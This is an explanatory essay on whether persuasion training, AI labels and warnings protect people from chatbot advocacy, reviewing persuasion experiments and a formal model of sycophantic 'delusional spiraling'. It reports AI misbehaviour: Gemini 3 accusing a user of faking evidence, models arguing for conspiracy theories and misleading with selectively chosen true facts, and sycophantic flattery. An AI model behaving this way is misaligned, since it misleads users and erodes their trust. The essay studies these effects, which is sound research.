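# Does teaching people to spot persuasion tactics protect them from AI advocacy?

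## AI advocacy and how protection against it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and converse. In experiments, talking with a chatbot changes people's political opinions, their beliefs about the world and how much they give to charity. Psychologists have studied for decades how people resist persuasion by other people. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried the same remedies against AI by teaching people to spot the tactics, labelling the AI as AI and warning people about it. Whether a remedy works depends a good deal on how the AI persuades and how the experimenter defines success.

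In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it the year was 2025, which the model denied. Mowshowitz (2025) quotes Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. Karpathy sent articles and images to prove the date, but the model accused him of faking them with generative AI. As evidence, it cited "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and tiny details in image-search thumbnails. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's web search off, and the model conceded once he turned it on.

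Someone asking about breaking news is in a weaker position than Karpathy, who knew what year it was. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that the AI search engine Perplexity denied the capture and said any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. This was a single reply, not an argument, but a user who believed it would have distrusted accurate reporting.

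AI advocacy here means an AI system arguing for a position, a product or its own answer, whether or not anyone instructed it to. This is wider than the usual definition. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts as persuasion only an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. That definition covers a campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes, or a shopping assistant that recommends a sponsor's product. It fits Karpathy's case badly, because nobody had told Gemini to convince him of anything. His case is an example of rhetorical defence, meaning the arguments and appeals an AI produces to uphold its answer when a user questions it. Researchers have also observed rhetorical defence when business consultants challenged GPT-4.

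Sycophancy, the remaining form of advocacy, seems like the opposite of the previous one. It is an AI's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when the user is wrong, and it counts as advocacy because it pushes people further into a view they already hold. One model can show both behaviors. Gemini 3 would not concede the date to Karpathy, yet Mowshowitz complained that it readily flatters users and reverses itself.

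### How far AI moves people, and why

The largest body of evidence is about politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them towards one side, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points towards the side it argued for, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them 9.1.

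*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) compares a ten-point shift in opinion to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. That seems about right for the average person, but ten points is still a good deal more than the 6.1 points that people moved after only reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o.

The experimenters also varied the models' instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and models told to use moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points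 more movement.

That last figure is a correlation, and conversations with more claims may differ in other ways too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where newer models beat elite competitive debaters. The models replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then held the AI to human length and speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the debaters, who had been coached by then, disappeared. These limits change more than the number of facts, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of facts, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI was winning through charm.

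Across the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The false claims seem to be a by-product rather than the reason the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

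A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift. In the debater experiments, an AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. The models and issues differed, so the two results can't be combined to estimate a rate of decay, but both show that the effect of a single conversation fades. Many people talk to a chatbot every day, and none of these experiments tested what months of that would do. The effect outside the laboratory could also be smaller, because the participants were paid to sit through a political argument. Simon is calm mainly because a persuader outside the laboratory has to get people's attention first.

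Persuasion by facts does not necessarily favour the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safety guardrails raised belief by 13.7 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference well within chance. The ordinary GPT-4o did about the same, as did three of the four newer models in a later study. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory, and people assigned to hear it argue for the theory ended up believing it less.

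These figures are before-and-after changes, and the study had no group that did not receive the argument, so part of each change could come from answering the same question twice. That would not explain the gap of nearly 26 points between the two randomly assigned groups.

### Is there a trick to spot?

Lessons on persuasion tactics teach people to look for features such as scare language or false either-or choices, which a list of thirty plausible facts does not contain. To protect themselves, listeners would have to check the facts, and Costello and colleagues point out that people cannot do that in the middle of a conversation. Listeners also do not seem to sense when claims are false. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) to the listener's feeling that the persuader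 had lied or made things up.

Even a diligent fact-checker might be misled, because an AI can argue for a false conclusion using only true claims. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote a conspiracy theory using only accurate information. It sometimes declined, but when it complied, its arguments had 64 per cent of their usual effect. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

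A thorough answer to an honest question looks just like AI advocacy that supplies many facts, so people taught to treat a large number of facts as a warning sign would have trouble telling the two apart.

Learning to spot tactics may help more when an AI is trying to get people to act than when it is trying to change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The fact-heavy strategy came last of eight. Getting people to plan exactly how they would act, or to agree to a small step and then a larger one, worked better, and people could learn to recognise such tactics. But the fact-heavy strategy still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for the best one, so a user who saw through every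 named technique would remain quite persuadable. Rhetorical defence may be another partial exception, since accusing Karpathy of forgery was a visible tactic, whatever one makes of the "dead giveaways".

### Training, labels and warnings

The protections that researchers have tried differ in when they reach the user and in how much they reveal about the particular system.

- Training comes before the encounter. Inoculation builds resistance by warning of a coming attack on a person's view and showing a weakened form of it with a rebuttal. Technique-based training is inoculation that teaches how a manipulative technique works, whatever the topic. A booster is a short repeat or reminder, given to keep resistance from fading.
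- Labels are attached to a particular message or chat. An identity label is a notice that the message or chat partner is AI. An intent disclosure is a notice that this particular system is trying to persuade, sometimes with its aim or instructions.
- Warnings can be much vaguer. A general warning is a notice that AI systems can be biased, flattering or instructed to persuade, without any information about what this one is doing. Forewarning is the older term in psychology for telling people, before a message arrives, that someone will try to persuade them or what the argument will be.

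Correcting the record afterwards is different from all of these. Costello and colleagues told the participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the model had misled them, and a second AI then rebutted the model's specific false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. The result is impressive, but the correction combined a disclosure with a detailed rebuttal, and a label on a chat window supplies only the disclosure.

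### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

If a company says that a label on its chatbot works, it could mean that more users noticed the chatbot was trying to persuade them, that users trusted the chatbot less or thought it less honest, or that users' opinions and choices changed less than they would have without the label. Only the third is protection from the persuasion itself. It is also the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison group and a lot of people.

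Someone can notice a persuasion attempt and think less of the persuader without resisting the message. For example, a customer can know that a salesman is on commission, dislike him for it, and still buy the car because his argument about fuel costs was good.

In these experiments, people's ratings of an AI did not always match how far it changed their beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants rated the pro-conspiracy model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it. Yet it moved their beliefs no further than the debunking model did. They also judged the two models about equally unbiased. The ratings are a little uncertain, because the debunking model scored higher in a pooled analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations where the model followed its instructions. The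 first study still shows a mismatch between ratings and belief change.

Persuasion can also affect opinions and actions differently. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style and found essentially no correlation (0.05) between how much each increased support for a petition and how much it increased signing. With only 15 combinations, they could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, a warning that softens people's opinions might not change what they sign, buy or donate, and researchers would have to measure those actions to find out.

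### Reading the numbers

In a hypothetical experiment, participants rate a policy from 0 to 100, talk with an AI that argues for it, and rate it again. Half of them, chosen at random, read a warning first. The control participants, who saw no warning, move 12 points towards the AI's position, while the warned participants move 6.

The warning reduced the movement by 6 points, or 50 per cent. The percentage needs more care, because halving a 2-point effect also gives 50 per cent. It also depends on the baseline. "Control" in this example means people who had the persuasive conversation without a warning, whereas in Hackenburg and colleagues' work it means people who had no persuasive conversation. If the example also had a group of that second kind, who chatted about something neutral, and their ratings rose by 2 points, the persuasion effect, meaning the change a conversation causes compared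 with that group, would be 10 points without the warning and 4 with it. The warning would still reduce the effect by 6 points, but that would now be 60 per cent.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report a standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If the difference is 6 points and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.3. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels can mislead. Costello and colleagues' 13.7-point rise in conspiracy belief has an effect size of 1.18 (on g, a close relative of d), well above the threshold for large. Dividing 13.7 by 1.18 gives a standard deviation of under 12 points, presumably because everyone had picked a theory they were unsure about and so started near the middle of the scale. With a standard deviation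 of 20 points, the same rise would give an effect size of about 0.7.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. With 200 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval around the 6-point reduction runs from about 2 to about 10, so the data are roughly consistent with anything from a warning that barely helps to one that removes most of the movement. With 50 people in each group, the interval runs from about −2 to 14. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment could not rule out that the warning did nothing. People often misread such results from small studies as showing that the warning fails, but they don't show that either.

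A smaller persuasion effect is also good only if the AI was wrong. Research on misinformation therefore separates discernment, the ability to tell misleading from sound content, from response bias, a general tendency to believe or doubt everything. Costello and colleagues tested one model that promoted conspiracy theories and one that debunked them. A warning that halved the effect of both would have prevented about 7 points of added belief in a conspiracy theory among people who talked to the first model, and about 6 points of correction among those who talked to the second.

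## Theories of how knowing a tactic weakens it

Psychologists and marketing researchers have four main explanations of why knowing about a persuasion attempt might help someone resist it, all decades older than chatbots. Each involves different mental steps, so a measure that helps with one may not help with another. In a chat, the user has to take those steps while reading one long reply after another.

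### Recognising a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that research on persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to respond to them. *The influence of advertising on compulsive buying* explains that it also includes beliefs about whether a tactic is effective and appropriate, and about the consumer's own goals in dealing with it. Those goals don't necessarily include resisting. Shoppers use persuasion knowledge to form a sound opinion of the product and the seller, and sometimes that opinion is that the product is good.

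The central idea is that recognizing a tactic changes what it means to the listener. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits her. She takes this as his opinion of the jacket until she hears him say the same to the next three people. She then recognizes the compliment as a way of selling jackets and learns very little from it about how she looks. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* applies the idea to information that is left out. If a restaurant's hygiene grade is missing from the review site Yelp, a diner may assume a glitch, but a diner who has thought about why a business might omit its grade may take its absence as a bad sign.

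For this change of meaning to reduce persuasion, the listener has to notice the act, connect it with the persuader's aim, and reconsider what it is worth as evidence. She then has to apply that discount to her judgment of the product or policy, not just of the persuader. Fransen and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, say only that the change of meaning may lead to resistance. They add that it can become a stereotype, such as the belief that all advertising is untruthful, which is general distrust rather than discernment. Drawing on persuasion knowledge can even make a persuader more credible, as Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed across four studies in *Beyond Skepticism*. This would make sense if customers have good reason to trust some tactics, such as offering a money-back guarantee.

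People can use what they know about persuasion only if it comes to mind. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how accessible those motives are and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Someone working through a dense argument about pensions has little to spare. A listener who believes that only other people are fooled may also fail to apply her knowledge to herself, even if she can name every tactic.

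A prompt can make up for some of this. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people focused on avoiding losses with people focused on gains. It reports that prompting the gain-focused people to suspect manipulation made them react much as the loss-focused people did. The study measured how they rated a brand, which is closer to measuring what they thought of the persuader than how far they were persuaded.

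The model predicts that people will have trouble with the first step when they are talking to a chatbot. They gain persuasion knowledge from advertisements and sales pitches, but a chatbot that answers an objection appears to be doing what the user asked. Disclosing the intent to persuade would reveal the motive. This would probably change how users interpret flattery or urgency more than how they interpret facts, because a true statement about hospital waiting times remains true regardless of who makes it or why. Users have to work out why the chatbot presented those facts and left out others, which is much harder.

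### Arguing back in advance

Forewarning works differently because it can take effect before the persuader has said anything. The usual explanation is anticipatory counterarguing, which *Multiple Routes to Resisting Attitude Change* (Wegener, Petty and colleagues, 2004) traces to 1977 work by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. For example, a student learns that a speaker will shortly argue for harder final exams. She dislikes the idea and thinks of reasons against it while she waits, so when the speech comes, she already has objections in mind.

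Counterarguing takes time, some knowledge of the subject and a reason to bother. If the message comes right after the warning, people have to counterargue while they listen. Even with plenty of time, someone who knows little about a topic such as the regulation of shipping insurance may not be able to think of any counterarguments. In a review of the research, Valli and Nai (2022) write that counterarguing is most effective when people are both motivated and able to process the message.

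People can prepare objections only if a warning gives the topic and the side, but a warning that someone will try to persuade them about something unspecified can still affect how they listen. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, warned some students but not others that a message was meant to persuade. The warning reduced persuasion, and the warned students produced more counterarguments and fewer favourable thoughts. These effects were larger when the issue affected the students directly. By that logic, a notice on a chatbot should help most on questions that users already care about, and least on the dull or unfamiliar ones that they are most likely to ask a chatbot.

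Warnings do not always make people resist persuasion. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the experiments on forewarning. They note that people who want to seem open-minded may move towards the middle when they hear that an argument is coming. Others may shift towards the persuader's side in advance, so that they do not look as if they were easily talked into it. Resistance is more likely when the warning makes people want to protect an attitude they already hold.

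Closer attention may also help the persuader. Knowles and Linn (2004), in *The Importance of Resistance to Persuasion*, describe scrutiny as one form of resistance, in which people who know they are targets examine each point more carefully and so reject the weak ones and accept the strong ones. If an AI's case consists of plausible facts that the user cannot immediately fault, a warning that makes her read more carefully could leave her more convinced.

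The classic theory also assumes that the persuader cannot reply to objections. Suppose the student raises three good objections with a chatbot, and it answers each in detail within seconds. If she accepts the answers, her preparation protects her only until the third one, and she may end up less confident than if she had never raised her objections. But an objection may leave some doubt about the chatbot's case even after it is answered. Experiments with fixed speeches cannot settle this. The theory does at least suggest that the protection from a warning should shrink over a long conversation unless the user can keep producing new objections.

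### Practising against a weakened attack

The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, proposed that people are easily talked out of things everybody believes because they mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. Such a belief resembles a body raised in a germ-free environment, which seems healthy until its first infection. The person holding it is very confident in it but has had no practice defending it.

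More supporting arguments do not solve the problem, because they seem obvious to the person. She needs to discover that someone could attack her belief and might have a point, which McGuire called "shock value" and later researchers call threat. A refutational defence creates this threat by presenting a counterargument and then refuting it. The refutation weakens that argument, and the threat motivates her to find further support for her belief.

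McGuire tested this with 168 students and four health beliefs that nearly all of them held, including that everyone should see a doctor once a year. To hide the purpose, he presented the session as a test of analytic thinking. Students read 600-word passages and underlined the main points. One passage defending annual doctor visits raised and refuted the objection that they would overwhelm medical facilities. A later passage attacked the belief with either the same objection at full strength or a different one.

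Without any attack, belief averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale. An attack with no defence lowered it to 9.94. Students who had already read a refutation of the same objections averaged 12.16, so the defence prevented almost 90 per cent of the drop. Students who had read refutations of other objections averaged 9.96, almost the same as those with no defence. Adding supporting arguments to the refutations raised the average after an attack with new objections to 11.25, about halfway between the group attacked with no defence and the group that was not attacked.

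McGuire attributed the failure against new objections to the attack coming straight away. In two earlier studies, where the attack came two days or a week later, refuting some objections had protected people against others. He suggested that people need time to find arguments for something they have never had to defend, and that the motive to look for them eventually fades. Protection against new arguments should therefore rise for a while and then decline.

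Giving people only supporting arguments raised their belief the most before an attack, to 13.48, but protected it the least against the attack. A course may therefore leave people feeling more certain while doing little to prepare them for opposing arguments.

The method protects false beliefs as well as true ones. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend.

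Later researchers have kept the outline of the theory but argued about the role of threat. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) describes a typical treatment as a message that tells readers their position is right, warns that they will meet arguments strong enough to make them doubt it, and then refutes two or three of those arguments. The warning and the refutations both create threat, though most of it comes from the warning. Research has consistently found that inoculation can build resistance, but more threat does not produce more resistance. It seems that threat only has to reach a certain level. Compton reports that researchers now doubt whether this threat is fear at all. A measure of how motivated people feel to defend their view fits the theory better than the older measure, which was closer to a measure of apprehension.

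A chatbot does not have to use the arguments that the training refuted. If the user has a good reply to one argument, the chatbot can move on to another. Technique-based training tries to address this problem by explaining a reasoning fallacy instead of refuting a particular claim. This should help against new arguments that contain the fallacy, but not directly against those that don't.

McGuire doubted that his results would carry over to controversial beliefs, whose holders already know that others disagree and do not need the shock of finding out. Most tests of AI persuasion use controversial political issues. He also warned that his results might depend on the form of the attack, an authoritative-sounding text full of facts that students had to read. Much of what persuasive chatbots write fits that description, but chatbots can also reply when a reader argues, which the texts in 1961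 could not.

### Pushing back against pressure

Jack Brehm published his theory of reactance in 1966. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes reactance as a motivational state that arises when something threatens or removes a person's freedom, and that drives her to restore it. Reactance to a message can therefore make her more attached to the option that the persuader wants her to give up, even if she can't rebut the message.

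To feel reactance, a person has to believe that the choice is hers, perceive an attempt to take it away, and care about keeping it. Threats to important freedoms produce more reactance than threats to trivial ones. Knowles and Linn explain that blatant, arbitrary or demanding requests provoke more reactance than subtle and legitimate ones. Weak threats seem to produce none, and very strong threats apparently overwhelm it.

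A chatbot that politely answers every objection should provoke very little reactance, because the user started the conversation, can end it at any time, and receives what looks like information instead of an order. Rhetorical defence is more likely to provoke it, particularly the kind that Karpathy met when Gemini accused him of faking evidence. Protective measures could also provoke reactance, because a label that orders people not to trust a chatbot is also telling them what to think.

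A persuader can deliberately lower reactance. Wegener and colleagues describe an experiment by Linn and Knowles in which a persuasive appeal became more effective when it acknowledged that the reader would probably want to disagree. A chatbot that reminds users they can reject its advice might gain influence in the same way. A company could, in good faith, include such a reminder in an intent disclosure.

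A more basic weakness of reactance as a defence is that pressure triggers it, whether or not the claim is true. People would feel it towards a pushy chatbot that was right about a vaccine, but not towards a gentle one that was wrong.

### Five true facts and an unknown number of hidden ones

A listener may have time and motivation, and know that the speaker picks only facts that suit his case, yet still be unable to work out what to believe, as a small calculation shows.

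She starts 50 per cent sure of a claim, which is odds of 1 to 1. Each relevant fact points either for the claim or against it. The probability that a fact points in favour is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if the claim is false. A favourable fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, it multiplies her odds by 1.5. An unfavourable fact divides them by 1.5.

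An advocate now shows a listener all five favourable facts, each of them true, and hides the rest. A naive listener treats the five as a fair sample and multiplies her even odds by 1.5 for each, which gives about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. An informed listener knows that every hidden fact must be unfavourable, so she should also divide by 1.5 for each of those, but to do that she needs to know how many there are.

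| Facts that exist | Unfavourable facts hidden | What the informed listener should believe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 15 | about 2% |

The advocate behaves the same way in all three rows, and the listener sees the same thing. If she knows the tactic, she knows that facts may be missing, but not how large the pool is.

She can guess how many facts exist. Suppose she thinks that pools of 5, 10 and 20 facts are equally likely, whether or not the claim is true. If she weighs each pool size by how probable it makes exactly five favourable facts, she gives the claim about a 49 per cent chance of being true, which is correct given what she knows. But if only five facts exist, she gives too little weight to a good case, and if twenty exist, she gives roughly even odds to a claim that should get a 2 per cent chance.

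The calculation also assumes that the advocate stopped at five facts because he had run out of favourable ones. An advocate with hundreds of facts to choose from could find five favourable ones whether or not the claim was true, so a listener who knew that he had stopped for lack of time should stay close to 50 per cent. Chatbots, too, usually stop before they run out of favourable facts. In the debater experiments described earlier, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation when nobody limited it, and that number probably depended more on the length of the chat than on the evidence. A chatbot's ability to answer every objection is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

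To do better, the listener needs information about the facts the assistant chose from. She could look for the strongest facts on the other side, or consult a source that had no reason to favor either side. A label such as "this assistant argues for one side" might prompt her to do so, but it does not give her that information.

### A model of a chatbot that agrees with its user

Unlike the advocate in the example, who had a fixed position, a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user thinks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of this case. The work was prompted by reports of people who became certain of outlandish things over long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using one for office work and within weeks came to believe that he was trapped in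 a false universe.

In the model, a user talks with a bot about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is "safe", and the user starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. In each of 100 rounds, she says "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match her current belief. The bot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it, as in the example above. It reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

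An impartial bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, true or not. The researchers varied the probability of a sycophantic reply from 0 to 1 and ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading chatbots. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

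With an impartial bot, spirals happened very rarely, through bad luck in the evidence. With a bot that was always sycophantic, they happened in half of the conversations. With that bot, the user learned nothing about the world and became certain of whichever answer she had voiced first. Even at a sycophancy level of 10 per cent, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial bot.

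Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims unrelated to the user's opinion, to check whether false statements alone were responsible for the spirals. This bot caused spirals too, but fewer. Random errors don't pile up in the same way, because the user's growing belief doesn't affect what she hears next.

#### Why true statements are not enough

The researchers stopped the bot from making things up by letting it choose only between the two true pieces of evidence it had drawn. Spirals were less common but still increased with sycophancy, and were again significantly above the impartial level at 10 per cent.

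The reason is that a fully sycophantic but truthful bot can choose which of its two pieces of evidence to report. An impartial bot reports evidence of danger 40 per cent of the time. If a user says that vaccines are dangerous, the sycophantic bot can report true evidence of danger whenever at least one piece points that way, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. If she says that they are safe, it reports such evidence only when both pieces point to danger, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

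When her belief in danger is at 50 per cent, the two cases average out to the same 40 per cent that an impartial bot would give, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But as she becomes more worried, she voices the worry more often and gets more support for it. Above about 71 per cent, more than half of what she hears supports danger, and she tends to drift away from the truth. Three more worrying facts than reassuring ones can take her from 50 to 77 per cent, even though the bot has told her nothing false and had no plan to convince her of anything.

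#### What users gain from knowing about sycophancy

So far, the simulated user has assumed that the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows how sycophantic replies work but not how often this bot gives them. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates both her estimate of that rate and her belief about vaccines.

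Spirals became much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but between 10 and 50 per cent they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. From 60 per cent upwards they declined, because users soon recognise a bot that agrees with nearly everything. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to deal with because some of its replies are informative and the user is right to learn from them, and in an unlucky run the flattering ones look like honest evidence.

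When the researchers combined the two remedies, informed users of a truthful bot still spiralled more often than the impartial baseline once sycophancy reached 20 per cent. The truthful bot misled informed users more than the bots that made things up did. The researchers suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces of sycophancy than made-up claims do.

They compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics in which a prosecutor raises a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. If three of ten defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the judge convicts nobody without further evidence. The prosecutor then commissions a test that flags all three guilty defendants and three of the seven innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all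 six, including the three innocent defendants, without making any mistake in reasoning.

The informed user's risk is limited, which the paper's title rather obscures. If her picture of the bot is accurate, she should be wrong only about one time in a hundred when she is 99 per cent sure. Since she started at 50 per cent, she can spiral into the false answer in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Rates as high as one half occur among users who reason perfectly from a mistaken belief that the bot is impartial. In this model, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues fairly reply that a small rate matters when a billion people use chatbots.

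#### What the idealised users leave out

The informed user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic reply is produced and how strong each piece of evidence is, and she never forgets anything or gets tired. People who read "this chatbot may flatter you" learn less than this. Unlike her, real users also often want their theories to be right and like a bot that agrees with them. Torres suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but continued anyway. In the studies of real users that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it. One who accepted it described it as manipulation "just not in a bad way".

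The researchers treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That is reasonable as a limit on how well people reason, but it does not mean real people will be misled more often than she is. She takes every reply seriously and talks to nobody else for 100 rounds, while real users can ask a friend, search the web or lose interest. They also seem to give each fact far less weight than she does. The naive listener in the earlier example moved from 50 to 88 per cent on five facts, while people who heard about 37 claims from an AI in the debater experiments moved roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that caution is probably stubbornness, which would make them harder for a sycophantic bot to mislead but also harder for a truthful one to inform.

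## Experiments on warnings and sponsorship disclosure in advertising and advice

Researchers have tested warnings against human persuaders since the early 1960s. Their experiments cover forewarning, sponsorship labels, disclosed conflicts of interest and, to a lesser extent, training. Many measured whether people noticed the persuasion or what they thought of the persuader, and fewer measured whether people were persuaded less.

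### Warnings before a message

Wood and Quinn averaged the results of the forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses. One used attitudes measured between the warning and the message, and the other used attitudes measured after the message. In every experiment, the message argued against what people already believed and was due within 15 minutes of the warning.

Warned people moved less towards the message's position than people who received the message without a warning. The average difference across 17 studies was d = 0.38 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48), and the difference was in this direction in 16 of them. The message still seemed to have some effect on warned people. In seven studies with a comparison group that received neither warning nor message, warned people ended up closer to the message's position than that group (d = 0.21). If the two sets of studies were comparable,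 the warning would have removed 0.38 of a total effect of 0.59, or about two-thirds. This estimate is rough because the sets overlap only partly and the 0.21 is uncertain.

The protection depended on how much people cared about the topic. Six experiments varied the topic's importance, mostly by telling students that a policy such as compulsory final exams would start either soon or years later. The warnings produced strong resistance when the topic was important (d = 0.92) and none when it was not (d = 0.01). The larger figure is probably too high, because two small experiments from the same paper reported effects above 2. But three of the other four experiments also found more resistance on the more important topic.

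The wording of the warning hardly mattered. Resistance was about the same whether people learned only that someone would try to persuade them (0.45) or only the topic and the side (0.42). Reactance theory would predict more resistance to a warning about intent, which threatens a person's freedom more obviously. Giving people an unrelated task between the warning and the message had a larger effect, eliminating the resistance in three studies. This fits the idea that warnings work by giving people a reason to prepare objections. Someone who reads a notice on a chatbot and then concentrates on wording her question may not prepare any.

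Before the message arrived, warnings had the opposite effect. Across 20 studies, warned people shifted towards the position they expected to hear, by an average of 0.37. The shift was large when they expected the speaker to be an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected someone like themselves (−0.04, from only three studies). Wood and Quinn suggest that people agreed early to avoid feeling gullible later.

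Two findings support this explanation. The shift almost vanished when experimenters said that the message had been cancelled, so people had probably not reached a new opinion by thinking it through. The shift also appeared when people expected to answer a private questionnaire, so they were not simply trying to impress others. On topics that mattered to them personally, people's opinions moved away from the coming message, although only three studies tested this.

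The warning could therefore appear to backfire if researchers measured attitudes right after it, but appear to work if they waited until after the message. The later measurement is the relevant one for judging whether the warning protects people against persuasion.

### From noticing a label to changing an attitude

Sponsorship labels tell people that someone has paid for what they are watching or reading. A label protects a viewer only if she notices it, recognises the content as advertising, becomes more critical of it, and as a result thinks less favourably of the product than she otherwise would. Researchers call the recognition "conceptual persuasion knowledge" and the critical feelings "attitudinal persuasion knowledge".

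*Sponsorship disclosure* (Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens, 2012) tested sponsorship labels with 116 people and an MTV programme about trainers. Some viewers saw no label, some saw one for three seconds and some for six. The six-second label worked better than the three-second one at making viewers recognise the advertising, and this recognition made them more critical.

The timing and design of a disclosure also affect how well it works. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens found that a label shown before or during sponsored content gave viewers enough time to recognise that content and process it critically, which could lead to resistance. In *Using Eye Tracking to Understand the Effects of Brand Placement Disclosure Types*, the same researchers tracked the eye movements of 149 viewers. A logo with a sentence saying that the programme contained product placement worked best, and a logo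 alone worked worst. The difference came from how much attention viewers paid to the label and to the product.

#### Where the chain breaks

People often do not notice disclosure labels. Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review of 21 studies, *Informing Consumers about “Hidden” Advertising*, found that awareness of labels was rather low. *Too see, or not to see?*, a dissertation on political advertisements targeted at particular users, reports that most participants in its first study could not recall the label on a Facebook post. Red text and an icon made labels more effective at informing people.

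In another of the dissertation's studies, people who realised that an advertisement was targeted at them resisted it more and thought less of the politician. This fits the idea that recognising a tactic leads people to resist it, but the evidence is correlational. People who already distrust politicians may be more likely both to notice the targeting and to reject the message.

A label can also fail because people already know what it discloses. In *This Post Is Sponsored*, Boerman, Willemsen and Van der Aa (2017) showed people Facebook posts from either a celebrity or a brand, with or without the word "Sponsored". The label affected people's use of persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity, presumably because people already recognize a brand's own post as advertising.

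The evidence is weakest for the claim that recognizing a persuasion attempt changes people's attitudes. Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review, which I trust more than any single experiment, found inconsistent effects on how critically people process messages.

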